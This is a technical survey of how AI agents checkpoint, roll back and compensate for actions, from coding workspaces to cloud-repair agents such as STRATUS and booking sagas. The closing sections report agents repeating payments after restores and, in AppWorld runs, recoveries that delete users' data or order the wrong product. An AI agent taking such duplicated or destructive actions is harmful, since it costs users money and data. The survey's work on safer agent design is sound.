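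Yu and colleagues tested the method on two text-based simulations, one of household chores (ALFWorld) and one of science experiments (ScienceWorld), and on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools. Its average success rate was 47.0% with Qwen3-14B, 69.4% with DeepSeek-V3 and 76.5% with Qwen3.8-27B, which was 3.1, 6.6 and 3.0 percentage points above the best alternative for each model. For DeepSeek-V3, the best alternative was an agent with no recovery method. For the other two, it was Reflexion, in which the agent starts again with a written lesson from its first attempt. Reflexion beat the new method in one of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, GAIA with Qwen3.8-27B, by 52.6% to 50.7%.

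Rollbacks were rare, at about one per task on ScienceWorld. On that benchmark, DeepSeek-V3 succeeded on 76.8% of tasks with the full method, 70.5% with the memory but no rollback, and 69.4% with rollback but no memory. Flexible review times helped the two stronger models, but Qwen3-14B did just as well with a fixed schedule. Yu and colleagues did not run AgentRewind on their benchmarks, so the results do not show which method is better. Both teams found that restoring the state and keeping a lesson worked better together than either did alone.

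Rolling back to a good state can fail if the agent's memory keeps a wrong lesson from earlier attempts. In one household task, an agent had to put a clean cloth on a countertop. It first picked up a hand towel, and since it could hold only one thing, every later attempt to pick something up produced the message "Nothing happens." The agent's memory then recorded that it could not pick up the cloth. The first three rollbacks returned to points where the agent was already holding the towel. The fourth returned to the start, when its hand was empty, but the agent picked up the towel again and still avoided the cloth because of the recorded lesson. It rolled back nine times before running out of its 100 steps.

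The opposite also happened in a science task, where an agent tried to pick up a battery that was in another room. The simulation returned a message that seemed to be about the command's wording, and the memory recorded the wording as the cause. The rollback put the agent back in the room with the battery, where the same command worked. Restoring an earlier state can thus repair a fault that nobody has diagnosed correctly, but the agent learns nothing that would stop it from repeating the mistake.

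### Three levels of checkpoint

Many agent tools already offer some form of rollback. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li et al., 2026) examines 12 of them and sorts them by recovery boundary.

LangGraph and CrewAI, two frameworks for building agents, save their own state, such as messages, intermediate results and progress through a workflow, but not the files that an agent has changed. LangGraph saves after each round of steps, and CrewAI normally saves after each finished task.

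Hermes, a general-purpose agent, and Cline, a coding agent, both save copies of workspace files. Hermes saves them before it writes to a file or runs a command it recognizes as destructive, but skips files over 10 MB. Its rollback restores the files but removes only the latest turn of the conversation. Cline saves copies after file changes and terminal commands, and lets the user restore the files, the task history or both. Restoring only one can leave the files and the task history inconsistent, as described earlier.

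E2B runs agents' work in isolated virtual machines in the cloud and can save a whole machine, including its disk, memory and running programs. DeltaBox works at the same level but reduces the work of each snapshot by saving only what has changed since the last one. Such a snapshot would include the web service that AgentRewind left running, but not the agent's context if the harness runs on a different computer.

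Wu and colleagues ran 347 tasks with each of five tools, restored one randomly chosen checkpoint per run and checked for five kinds of failure. The table below covers the two that concern the agent's internal state. In the first, the agent depended on internal state that the checkpoint did not cover and that no longer matched the restored state. In the second, the restored parts came from different moments. For example, a record of a passed test might be restored alongside the version of the file from before the fix.

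| Tool | What it mainly saves | Needed state missing | Restored parts out of step |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Framework state | 300 runs (86%) | 0 |
| CrewAI | Framework state | 328 runs (95%) | 0 |
| Hermes | Workspace files | 254 runs (73%) | 240 runs (69%) |
| Cline | Workspace files | 284 runs (82%) | 249 runs (72%) |
| E2B | Whole machine | 0 | 0 |

LangGraph and CrewAI score zero in the last column because they save only one kind of state, so a mismatch with the files counts as missing state instead. The tools save at different moments, and Wu and colleagues caution against reading the counts as a ranking. The counts include any mismatch that could change a task's outcome, not only restores that ruined a task.

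AgentRewind combines the first two levels by saving the context and the workspace at the same moment. The system described in *Planarian* (2026) has a wider boundary and restores files, running programs and the state of remote services that the agent has changed, even if those services offer no checkpoints of their own. It leaves the context unchanged so that the agent remembers its failed attempts. AgentRewind's results suggest that a short note would help the agent more than the full record, but that comparison involved one model and a different system.

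### Several agents in one workspace

AgentRewind's tests used a single agent with the workspace to itself. Suppose instead that two agents share a folder. Agent A saves a checkpoint at 10:00, agent B adds a file at 10:05, and A rewinds at 10:10. If the checkpoint covers the whole folder, AgentRewind's restore procedure would delete B's file, because it removes any file it tracks that the checkpoint does not contain. B's context would still describe the file as present, so it would no longer match the folder, even though B never rewound.

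Cursor had a similar problem. In a 2025 forum post, *In 2.0 undo checkpoint is not agent-independent*, a user reported that undoing one agent's changes had undone the changes of all active agents up to that point. The reply called this a "critical regression" in the new multi-agent feature and advised the user to install a later version. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes the post in a survey of problems with 12 agent frameworks. In a later post, *Incomplete rollback to the checkpoint when working with subagents*, a user reported the opposite problem in a 2026 test version. When an agent had delegated work to other agents, a rollback reverted only the main agent's changes, and the user had to undo the rest by hand.

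If the harness recorded which agent made each change, it could undo only A's changes. That still fails when B has built on A's work. If A renames a function and B writes code that uses the new name, undoing only A's change leaves B's code calling a function that does not exist. Chandy and Lamport's snapshots rule out the same kind of inconsistency, in which one process has received a message that another never sent.

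One way to avoid such conflicts is to let agents work on separate branches. *AgentGit* (Li, Ping and colleagues, 2025) adds Git-like commands to LangGraph. An agent can save its state, return to a saved state or start a new branch from it, and work on one branch does not affect the others. The saved state includes the conversation, tool records and intermediate reasoning, but the paper does not mention workspace files, so two branches that write to the same folder could still overwrite each other's work.

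Li and colleagues describe merging branches with a check for conflicts, but their experiment tested neither merging nor recovery from errors. It measured the time and tokens needed to compare prompts in a four-step task, finding and summarizing research papers. The first step had one version and the other three had two prompts each, which makes eight combinations. Running each combination from the beginning takes 32 steps, but branching from saved results takes 15. AgentGit was the fastest of the four setups tested, although it used only slightly fewer tokens than LangGraph alone.

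For files, a common solution is Git's worktree feature. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) explains that each agent gets its own folder and branch, while all of them share one underlying history. An agent can then rewind its own folder without changing anyone else's. In a small test in *Aegis OS* (2026), three coding agents edited the same file. Only one agent's edits survived when they shared one copy, but all three agents' edits survived when they worked in separate copies that were merged at the end.

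Line-by-line merging can miss a conflict when A renames a function and B calls it by the old name on a different line. *Aegis OS* compiles the merged code before changing the shared files, which caught this conflict in all ten trials. A compiler would still miss two changes that compile together but defeat each other's purpose. Agents can also claim a file before editing it, and *AgentRoom* (2026) reports no conflicts of meaning in its main tests of this method. Claims would also simplify rollback, since each file would have only one agent's changes to undo at a time.

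Separate copies protect other agents only until the merge. Once B builds on A's merged work, a rollback by A can break B's work again. *CoAgent* (2026) points out that agents often work on live systems, such as production databases and running server clusters, that nobody can copy for each agent.

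## Undoing failed repairs in cloud operations

An agent that repairs a cloud service usually has to work on the live system, where a wrong fix can cause a second failure. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that undoes each failed repair before trying another.

### Four agents in a fixed order

STRATUS repairs services that run under Kubernetes, software that manages programs across many machines. Engineers give Kubernetes a description of the state they want, such as three running copies of a payment program, and it keeps adjusting the machines to match. STRATUS makes many of its repairs by changing that description.

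A state machine, a fixed set of stages with permitted moves between them, determines which agent runs next. The language model only chooses what each agent does during its turn. The detection agent looks for signs of failure, and the diagnosis agent traces failed requests through the system to find where they broke. Both can read the system but not change it. The mitigation agent plans a repair and carries it out. The harness then checks whether the original alert has cleared, test requests succeed and every component is healthy. If any check fails, the undo agent reverses the changes and the mitigation agent tries again, using a written reflection on the last attempt, for up to nine retries.

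The harness saves the earlier state of each object that the mitigation agent changes. The undo agent restores these states one by one, starting with the latest, and cannot choose which changes to reverse. The harness blocks some destructive commands, such as deleting a namespace (a group of resources). It makes others reversible, for example by moving a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it. Where Kubernetes allows it, the agent also simulates a command to see the result before running it.

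### A wrong fix and a second attempt

In one test, a hotel-booking application had lost its storage classes, the named settings that tell Kubernetes how to create disks. Six databases could not start without their disks, and all 117 test requests failed.

The mitigation agent first blamed Consul, the directory the application's services use to find each other. It submitted a plan without changing anything, and the check failed. It then found that the database of hotel locations was waiting for a disk from a storage class called "geo-storage", which did not exist. The agent created the class but named Amazon's disk service as the supplier, which was wrong for the test cluster, so no disk appeared. It concluded that Kubernetes was failing to recognize the new class, and the attempt ended with the application still broken.

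The undo agent then deleted the new storage class. Kubernetes does not let anyone change the supplier of an existing class, so it would have rejected a corrected version with the same name if the faulty one had stayed.

The agent began its second attempt with a reflection that repeated both wrong explanations, and it restarted Consul unnecessarily. It then listed the existing storage classes, saw that they used a local disk supplier, and created all six missing classes, this time with that supplier. After a five-minute wait, the test requests succeeded. The rollback had removed the wrong fix from the cluster, but the wrong diagnosis had stayed in the agent's context. The same problem arose when agents rewound their own work.

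### Transactional no-regression

The safety rule behind STRATUS is called transactional no-regression. It requires that a repair attempt never leave the system worse than it found it. To make "worse" measurable, Chen and colleagues give each state s a severity:

μ(s) = w₁|A| + w₂|V| + w₃|L|

Here |A| is the number of active alerts, |V| is the number of broken service-level agreements (promises to customers about speed or availability), and |L| is the number of unhealthy machines. The positive weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each kind of problem counts. A total outage has infinite severity.

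Each repair attempt is a transaction of at most K commands. The harness records the state before the first command, s_pre, and compares it with the state after the last, s_post. It keeps the changes if

μ(s_post) ≤ μ(s_pre)

and otherwise undoes them all. If b is the severity when the detection agent first found the failure, the rule guarantees that μ(s) ≤ b in every state between attempts.

In the proof, the severity starts at b. Reading changes nothing, a kept attempt cannot raise the severity, and an undone attempt returns the system to its state before the attempt. So no step can raise the severity above b.

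The rule allows a system to get worse during a repair attempt, because many good repairs require it. In one of the paper's examples, moving work off a machine raises the severity from 12 to 18 before it falls to 9, so the harness keeps the change. In another, installing a bad version of a program raises the severity from 15 to 24 and then 30, so the harness restores the state with severity 15. Chen and colleagues call the intermediate states hidden because no other agent sees them, although customers still experience them.

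The guarantee also does not promise a repair. An agent that did nothing would satisfy it.

### When the assumptions fail

The proof needs three assumptions. The first is that only one agent can change the system at a time. STRATUS enforces this with a lock, but the lock covers only its own agents. If an engineer adds machines during a repair attempt, the extra capacity may lower the severity, and the harness will then keep the agent's change even if it was harmful. If the engineer instead edits a setting that the agent has just changed, an undo may overwrite the engineer's edit with the older value.

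Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a conflict between two agents in *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management*. Agent A's task is to delete a virtual machine permanently, while agent B's is to delete and recreate it. If B deletes it first, A's request fails, but A keeps retrying and eventually deletes B's replacement. If A deletes it first, B finds it gone and recreates it. Whether the machine exists at the end depends on timing, and neither agent learns the other's goal. A single lock on the whole cloud would prevent this, but it would also delay the many changes that do not conflict. CloudWeaver, the system the team is developing, instead locks only the resources that a change affects and reserves shared capacity, such as network addresses, in advance.

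The second assumption is that undo restores the earlier state exactly. If it restores only part of that state, the severity can end up above b, and leftover changes can build up over several retries. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that data inside applications and interactions with outside systems make perfect undo difficult, and some actions, such as sending a message, cannot be undone. Undo also needs a working control system, so the undo agent cannot reverse an attempt that disables the part of Kubernetes that accepts commands.

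Even restoring every setting may not undo the effects of a failed repair. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) includes test problems built around metastable failures, in which a brief disturbance leaves a system overloaded after the disturbance has passed. In one problem, programs wait only 50 milliseconds for a reply and retry up to 30 times. A brief shortage of processor time triggers so many retries that the retries keep the system overloaded. If a repair attempt set off a failure like this, undoing the attempt could leave the overload in place.

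The third assumption is that each attempt has a limited length, which STRATUS sets at 20 commands. Without a limit, one attempt could hold the lock indefinitely while the service got worse for customers, since the harness compares severities only at the end. Even 20 commands can take a long time or do a lot of damage. But a very low limit makes repair impossible. With GPT-4o, STRATUS solved none of the AIOpsLab benchmark's problems when limited to 3 steps and 53.5% when limited to 10, with little improvement beyond 15.

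The proof also assumes the system doesn't change while the agents are only reading, but real faults can get worse by themselves. If a program is slowly running out of memory, the severity may rise above b before any agent acts. A repair that slows the decline may then look harmful, and the harness will undo it.

### What the severity score misses

The hotel-booking incident shows a gap in the score. The faulty storage class probably raised no alert, so the formal rule would have left it in place even though it blocked the correct fix. The undo agent removed it only because STRATUS is stricter in practice than the rule and rolls back every attempt that fails the final checks.

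The score can also improve when a repair has failed or done harm. Restarting a program may clear an alert while the fault remains. Damaged data, weaker security settings or a slow loss of performance may not trigger an alert. If all three weights are 1, a repair that clears three minor alerts but breaks two service-level agreements lowers the severity by one, although customers may be worse off.

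### Results on AIOpsLab and ITBench

AIOpsLab and ITBench are benchmarks that test how agents handle faults introduced into live test applications. Chen and colleagues used 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab and 18 from ITBench. The table compares the share of these problems that STRATUS solved with the share solved by each benchmark's reference agent. The ITBench reference figures come from that benchmark's paper, not from side-by-side runs.

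| Model | AIOpsLab, reference agent | AIOpsLab, STRATUS | ITBench, reference agent | ITBench, STRATUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.2% | 69.2% | 9.2% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.7% | 23.1% | not reported | 19.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.4% | 23.1% | 5.7% | 28.0% |

STRATUS did better with every model but was slower and more expensive. With GPT-4o on AIOpsLab, it averaged 812 seconds and $0.88 per problem, compared with 223 seconds and $0.21 for the reference agent.

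Chen and colleagues removed undo and retry to see how much they contributed. The full system with GPT-4o solved nine of 13 problems on AIOpsLab. It solved two when limited to one attempt per problem, and three when it could retry but not undo the previous attempt's changes. Retrying therefore helped little unless the system first undid the failed attempt.

On ITBench, by contrast, STRATUS solved nine of 18 problems with or without undo, and two when limited to a single attempt. In eight of the problems, the fault disappeared when the agent restarted the affected programs, so there was little harmful change to undo. Chen and colleagues note that restarting may not work in real systems, where a wrong setting or broken disk would still be there afterwards. The ITBench result is therefore only weak evidence that STRATUS is good at repairs or that undo doesn't help.

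The AIOpsLab result is more informative, but it comes from 13 problems and one model. STRATUS solved 69.2% of the problems with the model's temperature set to 0, where output varies least, but between 33.3% and 56.4% at the four higher settings.

### Harder tests in 2026

SREGym has 90 problems and covers faults in hardware and operating systems as well as in applications. It hides the program that causes the fault, so an agent cannot switch that program off, and it checks the state of the live system instead of relying on alerts. Several members of the SREGym team also built STRATUS, which they compared with two general coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. They ran every problem with and without noise (brief disturbances unrelated to the fault).

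| Agent and model | Repaired, no noise | Repaired, with noise | Diagnosed and repaired, no noise | Diagnosed and repaired, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 61.1% | 54.8% | 39.6% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 41.9% | 27.4% | 26.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.6% | 76.3% | 60.7% | 53.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 63.7% | 61.9% | 53.3% | 45.9% |

Clark and colleagues credit undo and retry for STRATUS's narrow lead in repairs when there was no noise, though they did not test STRATUS without those features. Retrying did seem to make up for poor diagnosis. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and no noise, STRATUS repaired 61.5% of the failures it had misdiagnosed, averaging 3.8 attempts, compared with 1.9 when the diagnosis was right. With noise, it often ran out of time, averaging only 1.6 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and repairing 44.3% of those failures.

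All the agents tended to settle on the first plausible problem they found. On 13 problems with kinds of failure that the older benchmarks lacked, STRATUS with Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded at both diagnosis and repair only 17.9% of the time, and Claude Code 28.2%, even without noise. When a disk returned occasional read errors, the agents blamed how the application handled them, and none suggested checking the disk.

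Newer models do much better, at least on a smaller set of faults. In *Introducing Devin Oncall*, Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report that their company's agent diagnosed and repaired all 17 faults in SREGym-Lite with either GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. A competing agent, CloudThinker, also reached 100% with GPT-6 Astra. But in real systems, Rachleff and colleagues still find that agents stop at the first plausible cause, so they added a second agent to challenge the first's reasoning.

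### Repair agents in production

Many companies let agents investigate production failures but not repair them. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms for Amazon's coding tool Kiro. In one case, the agent produced a diagnosis less than 14 minutes after a 2:33 a.m. alarm, and an engineer decided what to do. Reads make up 96.9% of the agent's tool calls. *SuperDRI* (Zhu, Cahoon and colleagues) describes Microsoft's database troubleshooter, which also runs read-only queries.

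*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 language-model systems for running online services. Fourteen gave advice, six investigated without changing anything, and only two could make changes. Neither had been through a controlled test of whether it improved outcomes in production.

Some operators do report agents that make repairs on their own. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes such a system for a large cloud provider's network. One agent sorts incoming incidents, another plans the repair, a third carries it out, and a fourth verifies the result. The system saves a device's configuration before changing it and restores it automatically if the checks fail or the network's health gets worse. Before acting, it also estimates how many services and customers a mistake could affect, and passes the incident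 to a person if the number is too high.

The agents must earn authority separately for each type of incident. At first they only suggest actions. Later they act with a person's approval, then with a review afterwards, and finally alone. If too many repairs fail for one type of incident, the system automatically reduces the agents' authority for that type.

Malik reports that the agents resolve more than 90% of well-understood failures without human help, in minutes instead of hours. They make unnecessary repairs in less than 5% of cases, and none of these repairs affected customers. These figures are self-reported by the operator. The results from Rachleff and colleagues are also self-reported, by their customers, one of which says the agent handled half of its incidents from start to finish. The 90% figure excludes new and unusual failures, which still go to engineers. Malik says that "a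 small percentage" of attempts were rolled back and that every rollback finished in time, but gives no exact figure and does not say how the team confirmed that each one had fully restored the earlier state.

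## Compensating for actions that cannot be rolled back

A cloud repair agent can restore a saved configuration because its operator controls the system. An agent that books a flight or makes a payment cannot restore the airline's or bank's records, so it has to compensate for the action instead. In the original saga design for databases, programmers wrote each compensating transaction in advance. An agent chooses its actions as it runs, so its compensating actions need another source.

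### A trip that falls through

Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply sagas to teams of agents that plan and carry out a task together. Their system pairs each operation T_i with a compensating operation C_i. If operation T_j fails, the system runs

C_{j−1}, C_{j−2}, …, C_1

which compensates for the completed operations in reverse order. Suppose a traveller has €1,000 and asks for a flight, a hotel and a hire car, and no car is available:

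| Step | Action | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| T_1 | Book the flight for €400 | €600 |
| T_2 | Book the hotel for €300 | €300 |
| T_3 | Book the car, which fails | €300 |
| C_2 | Cancel the hotel, which keeps a €45 fee | €555 |
| C_1 | Cancel the flight for a full refund | €955 |

The traveller is no longer left with half a trip but has lost €45, and the same seat may cost more tomorrow. Compensation has produced a state that differs from the original but is acceptable at this fee. If the hotel kept the whole €300, finding a train to replace the car would be a better repair than cancelling.

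Cancelling in reverse order matters when a later booking depends on an earlier one. If the hotel gave a discount to the airline's passengers, cancelling the flight first could raise the price of a room the traveller still had.

Compensating for every step before a failure can cancel bookings that were fine. SagaLLM therefore records dependencies as triples (o_i, o_j, c_ij), meaning operation o_j depends on operation o_i under condition c_ij. In Chang and Geng's example of a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne, if the Cologne hotel is full, the record should show which bookings depend on it, so that the agents replan only the hotel and those bookings. SagaLLM also logs confirmation numbers and cancellation deadlines, which agents may need after they have dropped out of context.

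Separate validation agents check the work. Some check a single agent's output, for instance that the hotel booking covers every night. Others check that the agents' outputs fit together, for instance that the train leaves after the flight lands. Serious failures trigger compensation, while the system tries to correct minor ones directly. Chang and Geng justify this separation by citing Gödel's incompleteness theorems, but those theorems concern what formal systems can prove, not ordinary planning mistakes. The experiments on self-correction are better support, although they suggest that a validator built on the same model may miss the same errors.

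In March 2025, Chang and Geng gave four models planning problems and then changed the circumstances. In one problem, a family had to eat dinner at 6:00 p.m. and somebody had to watch the oven, but the father's flight was then delayed by three hours. Claude 3.7's new plan left the oven unattended, cut an hour's drive to 30 minutes and moved dinner to 6:30. In another, set before a wedding, an accident at 1:00 p.m. tripled driving times around an airport. DeepSeek R1's new plan sent a driver to the airport just after 1:00, although the driver had already arrived there at 12:40.

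SagaLLM records completed actions in a log that the planner cannot rewrite, and its validators keep the constraints in their own contexts. It applies a delay only to the rest of a journey. For example, if traffic triples the remaining travel time 10 minutes into a 40-minute drive, the total becomes 10 + 3 × 30 = 100 minutes.

Chang and Geng state that only SagaLLM handled the traffic alert correctly, but OpenAI's o1 also got everyone to the wedding on time. They give no success rates. The experiments were about timetables, so they are not evidence that the booking system can cancel a trip. All four models are far behind current ones.

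### Where the reverse calls come from

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had earlier proposed in *GoEX* that an agent's calls be paired with reverse calls. They argued that people can judge a result more easily than they can judge code that has not yet run, so an agent should act first and let its user undo the action. GoEX looks up the reverse call in a table. If the table has no entry, the model writes a reverse call, and GoEX records whether it worked. This record is meant to keep the model from getting the same call wrong twice, but a single error may still do serious damage.

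The name of a call may not be enough to show how to reverse it. Deleting a Slack message reverses sending one, but if the delete call takes a number of messages, the wrong number can delete other people's messages too. For files and some databases, GoEX tries the action and its reverse on a small copy and compares the result with the original. The model writes both the reverse action and this test, so it can repeat the same misunderstanding in both. Some reversals also need preparation, such as saving a copy of an email before deleting it, which GoEX would have to do to undo the deletion.

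*Planarian* does this preparation for every change it allows to a remote database. A program between the agent and the database saves the affected rows, makes the change and records the keys of any new rows, all in one transaction. To roll back, the program undoes the changes from latest to earliest, restoring the old rows and deleting the new ones, so no model has to work out the reverse call. In 50 database tasks, managing the files and the database together added 3% to the running time.

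The prototype handles only SQL, the standard language for databases, and assumes that nobody else changes the same data. If somebody does, a rollback can overwrite their change, as can also happen in cloud repair.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) adds compensation to existing agents without changing their code. RAC intercepts each tool call and writes it to a persistent log. When a call fails, RAC retries it if the fault looks temporary, then asks the model for an alternative. If neither works, RAC compensates for the completed actions in the log, latest first, and adds a report to the agent's context showing, for example, that a flight booking no longer exists.

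Developers can list the pairs in the agent's settings, for example by matching "book flight" with "cancel flight" and specifying that the cancellation needs the booking's confirmation reference. A tool's maker can instead put the pair in the tool's description under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, so that every agent using the tool can find it. RAC asks the model to propose a pair only if it finds no pair in either place, but most of the experiments relied on the model's proposals.

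### What Robust Agent Compensation achieved

In tests on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, an agent succeeded if it either completed a task or declined it and left no side effects. RAC succeeded in 97% of airline tasks, 100% of retail tasks and 99% of telecom tasks. SagaLLM did about as well, while a plain LangGraph agent succeeded in 82%, 90% and 45%. But RAC completed 99% of the telecom tasks, compared with 2% for SagaLLM and 1% for the plain agent. RAC used 176,000 tokens per telecom task, and SagaLLM used 100,000.

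Perera and colleagues also wrote three tasks with failures that the instructions did not mention. They ran each one three times with Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Task | Plain agent | Agent told to recover | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine fails temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| A machine fails permanently | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The third of three flight bookings fails | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

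The flight task is the clearest test of compensation, because the agent must cancel two bookings that succeeded. RAC did best and took less than half as long as SagaLLM, but it used 189,000 tokens, about twice as many. That token use is an exception to the paper's claim that RAC is at least 1.5 times as economical on complex problems. When Perera and colleagues repeated the flight task with GPT-5.4, all four systems failed in all three runs.

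SagaLLM's weakness was replanning. With its limits removed, it went through ten rounds of planning on the permanent machine failure, used five million tokens and carried out 34,000 unnecessary compensations before giving up. Perera and colleagues could not get the published code to work and received no reply from the SagaLLM team, so they repaired it themselves, and their repair may have caused some of the trouble.

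### Holding actions back until the plan is checked

Some failures are easier to prevent than to compensate for. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes an agent with €1,500 to spend on a trip. To save time, it books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel. Both bookings succeed and together exceed the budget by €100. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. If the software had held back both bookings until it added up the prices, it would have bought neither.

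*Cordon* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) holds actions back in this way. It makes file changes in a shadow copy, which the agent can read as if the changes were real, and keeps messages and other outward actions in an outbox. When the agent finishes, Cordon checks the files, the waiting actions and the information behind them together. It then either applies the file changes and releases the approved actions, or discards everything.

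Checking the whole task can reveal problems that checking each step separately would miss. In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a secret access key, summarizes the log, and drafts a message to colleagues. Each step is reasonable, but the summary may put the secret in the message. Cordon tracks which results came from which sources, so it can stop the message even if the summary no longer contains the exact key.

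The researchers built 45 risky tasks by combining nine kinds of existing defence with five kinds of risk. The existing defences stopped the harmful action in 14 tasks, detected it too late in five and missed it in 26. Cordon stopped it in all 45. Because the researchers designed the tasks around risks that Cordon checks for, the result is better evidence for the value of checking the whole plan than for how Cordon would perform elsewhere. On two ordinary benchmarks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

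Approving every flagged action raised the average time per task by 23%, from 25.55 to 31.35 seconds. Rejecting them all lowered it to 23.64 seconds, because the runs ended sooner. A person who has to read each request, or who is unavailable when it arrives, could add much more time.

Delaying an action also allows conditions to change before the agent acts. A hotel room that was free during the check may be taken by the time the agent sends the booking. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) therefore requires a successful check to remain valid until the agent acts on it. This is hard to guarantee with an outside hotel unless the hotel offers a temporary hold.

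Some actions cannot wait, because the agent needs the response before it can plan further. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of negotiation, where an agent learns the other side's reaction only by sending an offer. A system can also delay some actions and compensate for others. In the trip described in *Atomix* (2026), the agent can book the flight and hotel early because the flight hold is refundable and the hotel can be cancelled for a fee. The software holds back only the confirmation email, which nobody can recall.

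### When compensation goes wrong

A compensating action is another call to an outside service, and it can fail like any other. In RAC's published procedure, the first failed compensation ends the rollback and produces an error report. In the €1,000 trip example, if the hotel's cancellation page were down, RAC would report the problem and leave both the hotel and the flight booked.

Agents that work by clicking through ordinary programs often have no call for cancelling an action, so they must work out for themselves how to return to the intended state. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) counts that state as restored only if later actions produce the same results as they would have from the intended state, which is a stricter test than checking whether the screen looks right. The paper also warns that agents with weak recovery skills can push a task further off course by trying to repair it.

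Compensation can be a mistake when the agent doesn't know whether the original action happened. If a payment request times out and the agent sends a refund, it may refund a payment that never went through. Retrying the payment instead risks paying twice. A safer refund tool would itself check that the original payment went through before issuing a refund.

Other people may also respond to an action before the agent reverses it. Suppose an agent orders parts and withdraws the order an hour later, after the supplier has bought steel to make them. The withdrawal succeeds, but the supplier still has the steel. Trofimov and Novikov call this phantom compensation. The agent has no call that can undo the supplier's purchase, so the only reliable protection is to control when the supplier sees the order. The same problem can occur within the agent's own plan if one part reserves a room, another sends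 invitations naming it, and the first part then cancels the reservation.

Agents often lack the information to avoid these problems. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools on servers listed in the official MCP registry. Many of the tools carried the standard labels describing their behaviour, but those labels are only coarse hints and cannot fully express what an agent needs to know, such as how to check whether a call took effect or how to compensate for it.

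### Actions with no compensation

If an agent emails a password to a stranger, its owner can change the password, but that doesn't undo anything the stranger has already done with it. A leaked medical record can't be replaced the way a password can. An insurer can pay for an injury caused by a machine, but the payment doesn't heal it. *Revisable by Design* (2026) also counts an action as irreversible if compensation exists but costs too much, which would include a hotel booking where the hotel keeps the whole €300 after a cancellation.

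RAC treats a tool with no known compensation as harmless. Perera and colleagues chose this rule because stopping for every such tool would block ordinary actions like printing text. But the rule also allows irreversible actions, which most need a check. Planarian's rule is safer because it blocks any remote change that the system cannot prepare to reverse, though this also blocks some useful work.

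Other designs assess how reversible an action is before running it. *POLAR* (2026) treats reversibility as a matter of degree. Its software searches for a sequence of calls that would undo a proposed action and rejects the action if its reversibility is too low. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) instead uses a register in which people declare how reversible each tool's actions are, and it treats disclosing information separately. The classification doesn't use a model, so the same call always gets the same result, but a wrong entry in the register gives a wrong result every time.

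When an irreversible action must remain possible, designers can limit the damage. Patil and colleagues suggest letting an agent read email but not send it, and giving it only the passwords its task requires. They also recommend dry runs, in which a service shows what a call would do without doing it, so the user can approve the result first.

Designers can also put irreversible actions last. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that taking one early limits every later correction, and argues that an agent should be able to wait when it is unsure. If the agent with €1,500 had booked the hotel first and then checked the flight price, it would have learned it was €100 short while it could still cancel the hotel.

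## Payments made twice after a restore

An agent can compensate for an action only if it knows the action happened, and a restore can erase that knowledge. Zheng and colleagues, in their paper on ACRFence, give the example of a user who asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent generates a random reference number, and the bank carries out the transfer. The agent then asks another service to confirm the receipt, gets a garbled reply and crashes. The harness restores the last checkpoint, taken before the transfer. The restored context shows a payment still to be made, so the agent writes a new request with a new reference number. The bank has never seen that number, so it pays again. Bob has now received $1,000, and both transfers look ordinary in the bank's records.

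### Why idempotency keys do not prevent it

An idempotency key stops a duplicate only if the retry uses the same key. An ordinary program saves the key and resends it. The agent in the example created its key, the reference number, after the checkpoint, so the restore erased it. A later checkpoint would have kept the key, but the model would still have had to copy it into the new request, and rounding differences in the graphics processors can change what a model writes even at temperature 0.

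Zheng and colleagues tested this with Claude Code running on the Qwen3-32B model. Their simulated bank detected duplicates by reference number. The agent paid twice in all ten runs with a restore and in none of the ten runs without one. The restore therefore caused the duplicates, although the test does not show how often real agents crash at such a bad moment.

The same researchers collected at least 45 problem reports from users and developers of 12 agent frameworks, with at least one for each framework. LangGraph ran tools again after a resume, CrewAI sent emails twice, and the automation tool n8n charged customers repeatedly. None of the 12 guaranteed that an external effect would happen exactly once. Some of the reports concern ordinary retries or parallel runs rather than restores.

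### How often agents repeat an action

Agents also repeat actions without a restore. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied recorded runs in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps in which agents write blocks of code to shop, send messages or make payments. If a block fails at its third call, the first two may already have taken effect. In 70.6% of such cases, the agent rewrote the block and repeated the completed calls.

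Repeating a call is sometimes correct, so Trofimov and Novikov checked a sample against what each task allowed. Of the 143 recoveries whose outcome they could determine, 30 did harm. Weighted to represent all the recorded runs, the harmful share is 24.6%, plus or minus roughly ten percentage points. Twenty of the 30 duplicated an effect, and the other ten deleted the user's data or took a new, wrong action, such as ordering the wrong product. All 30 errors remained when the run ended.

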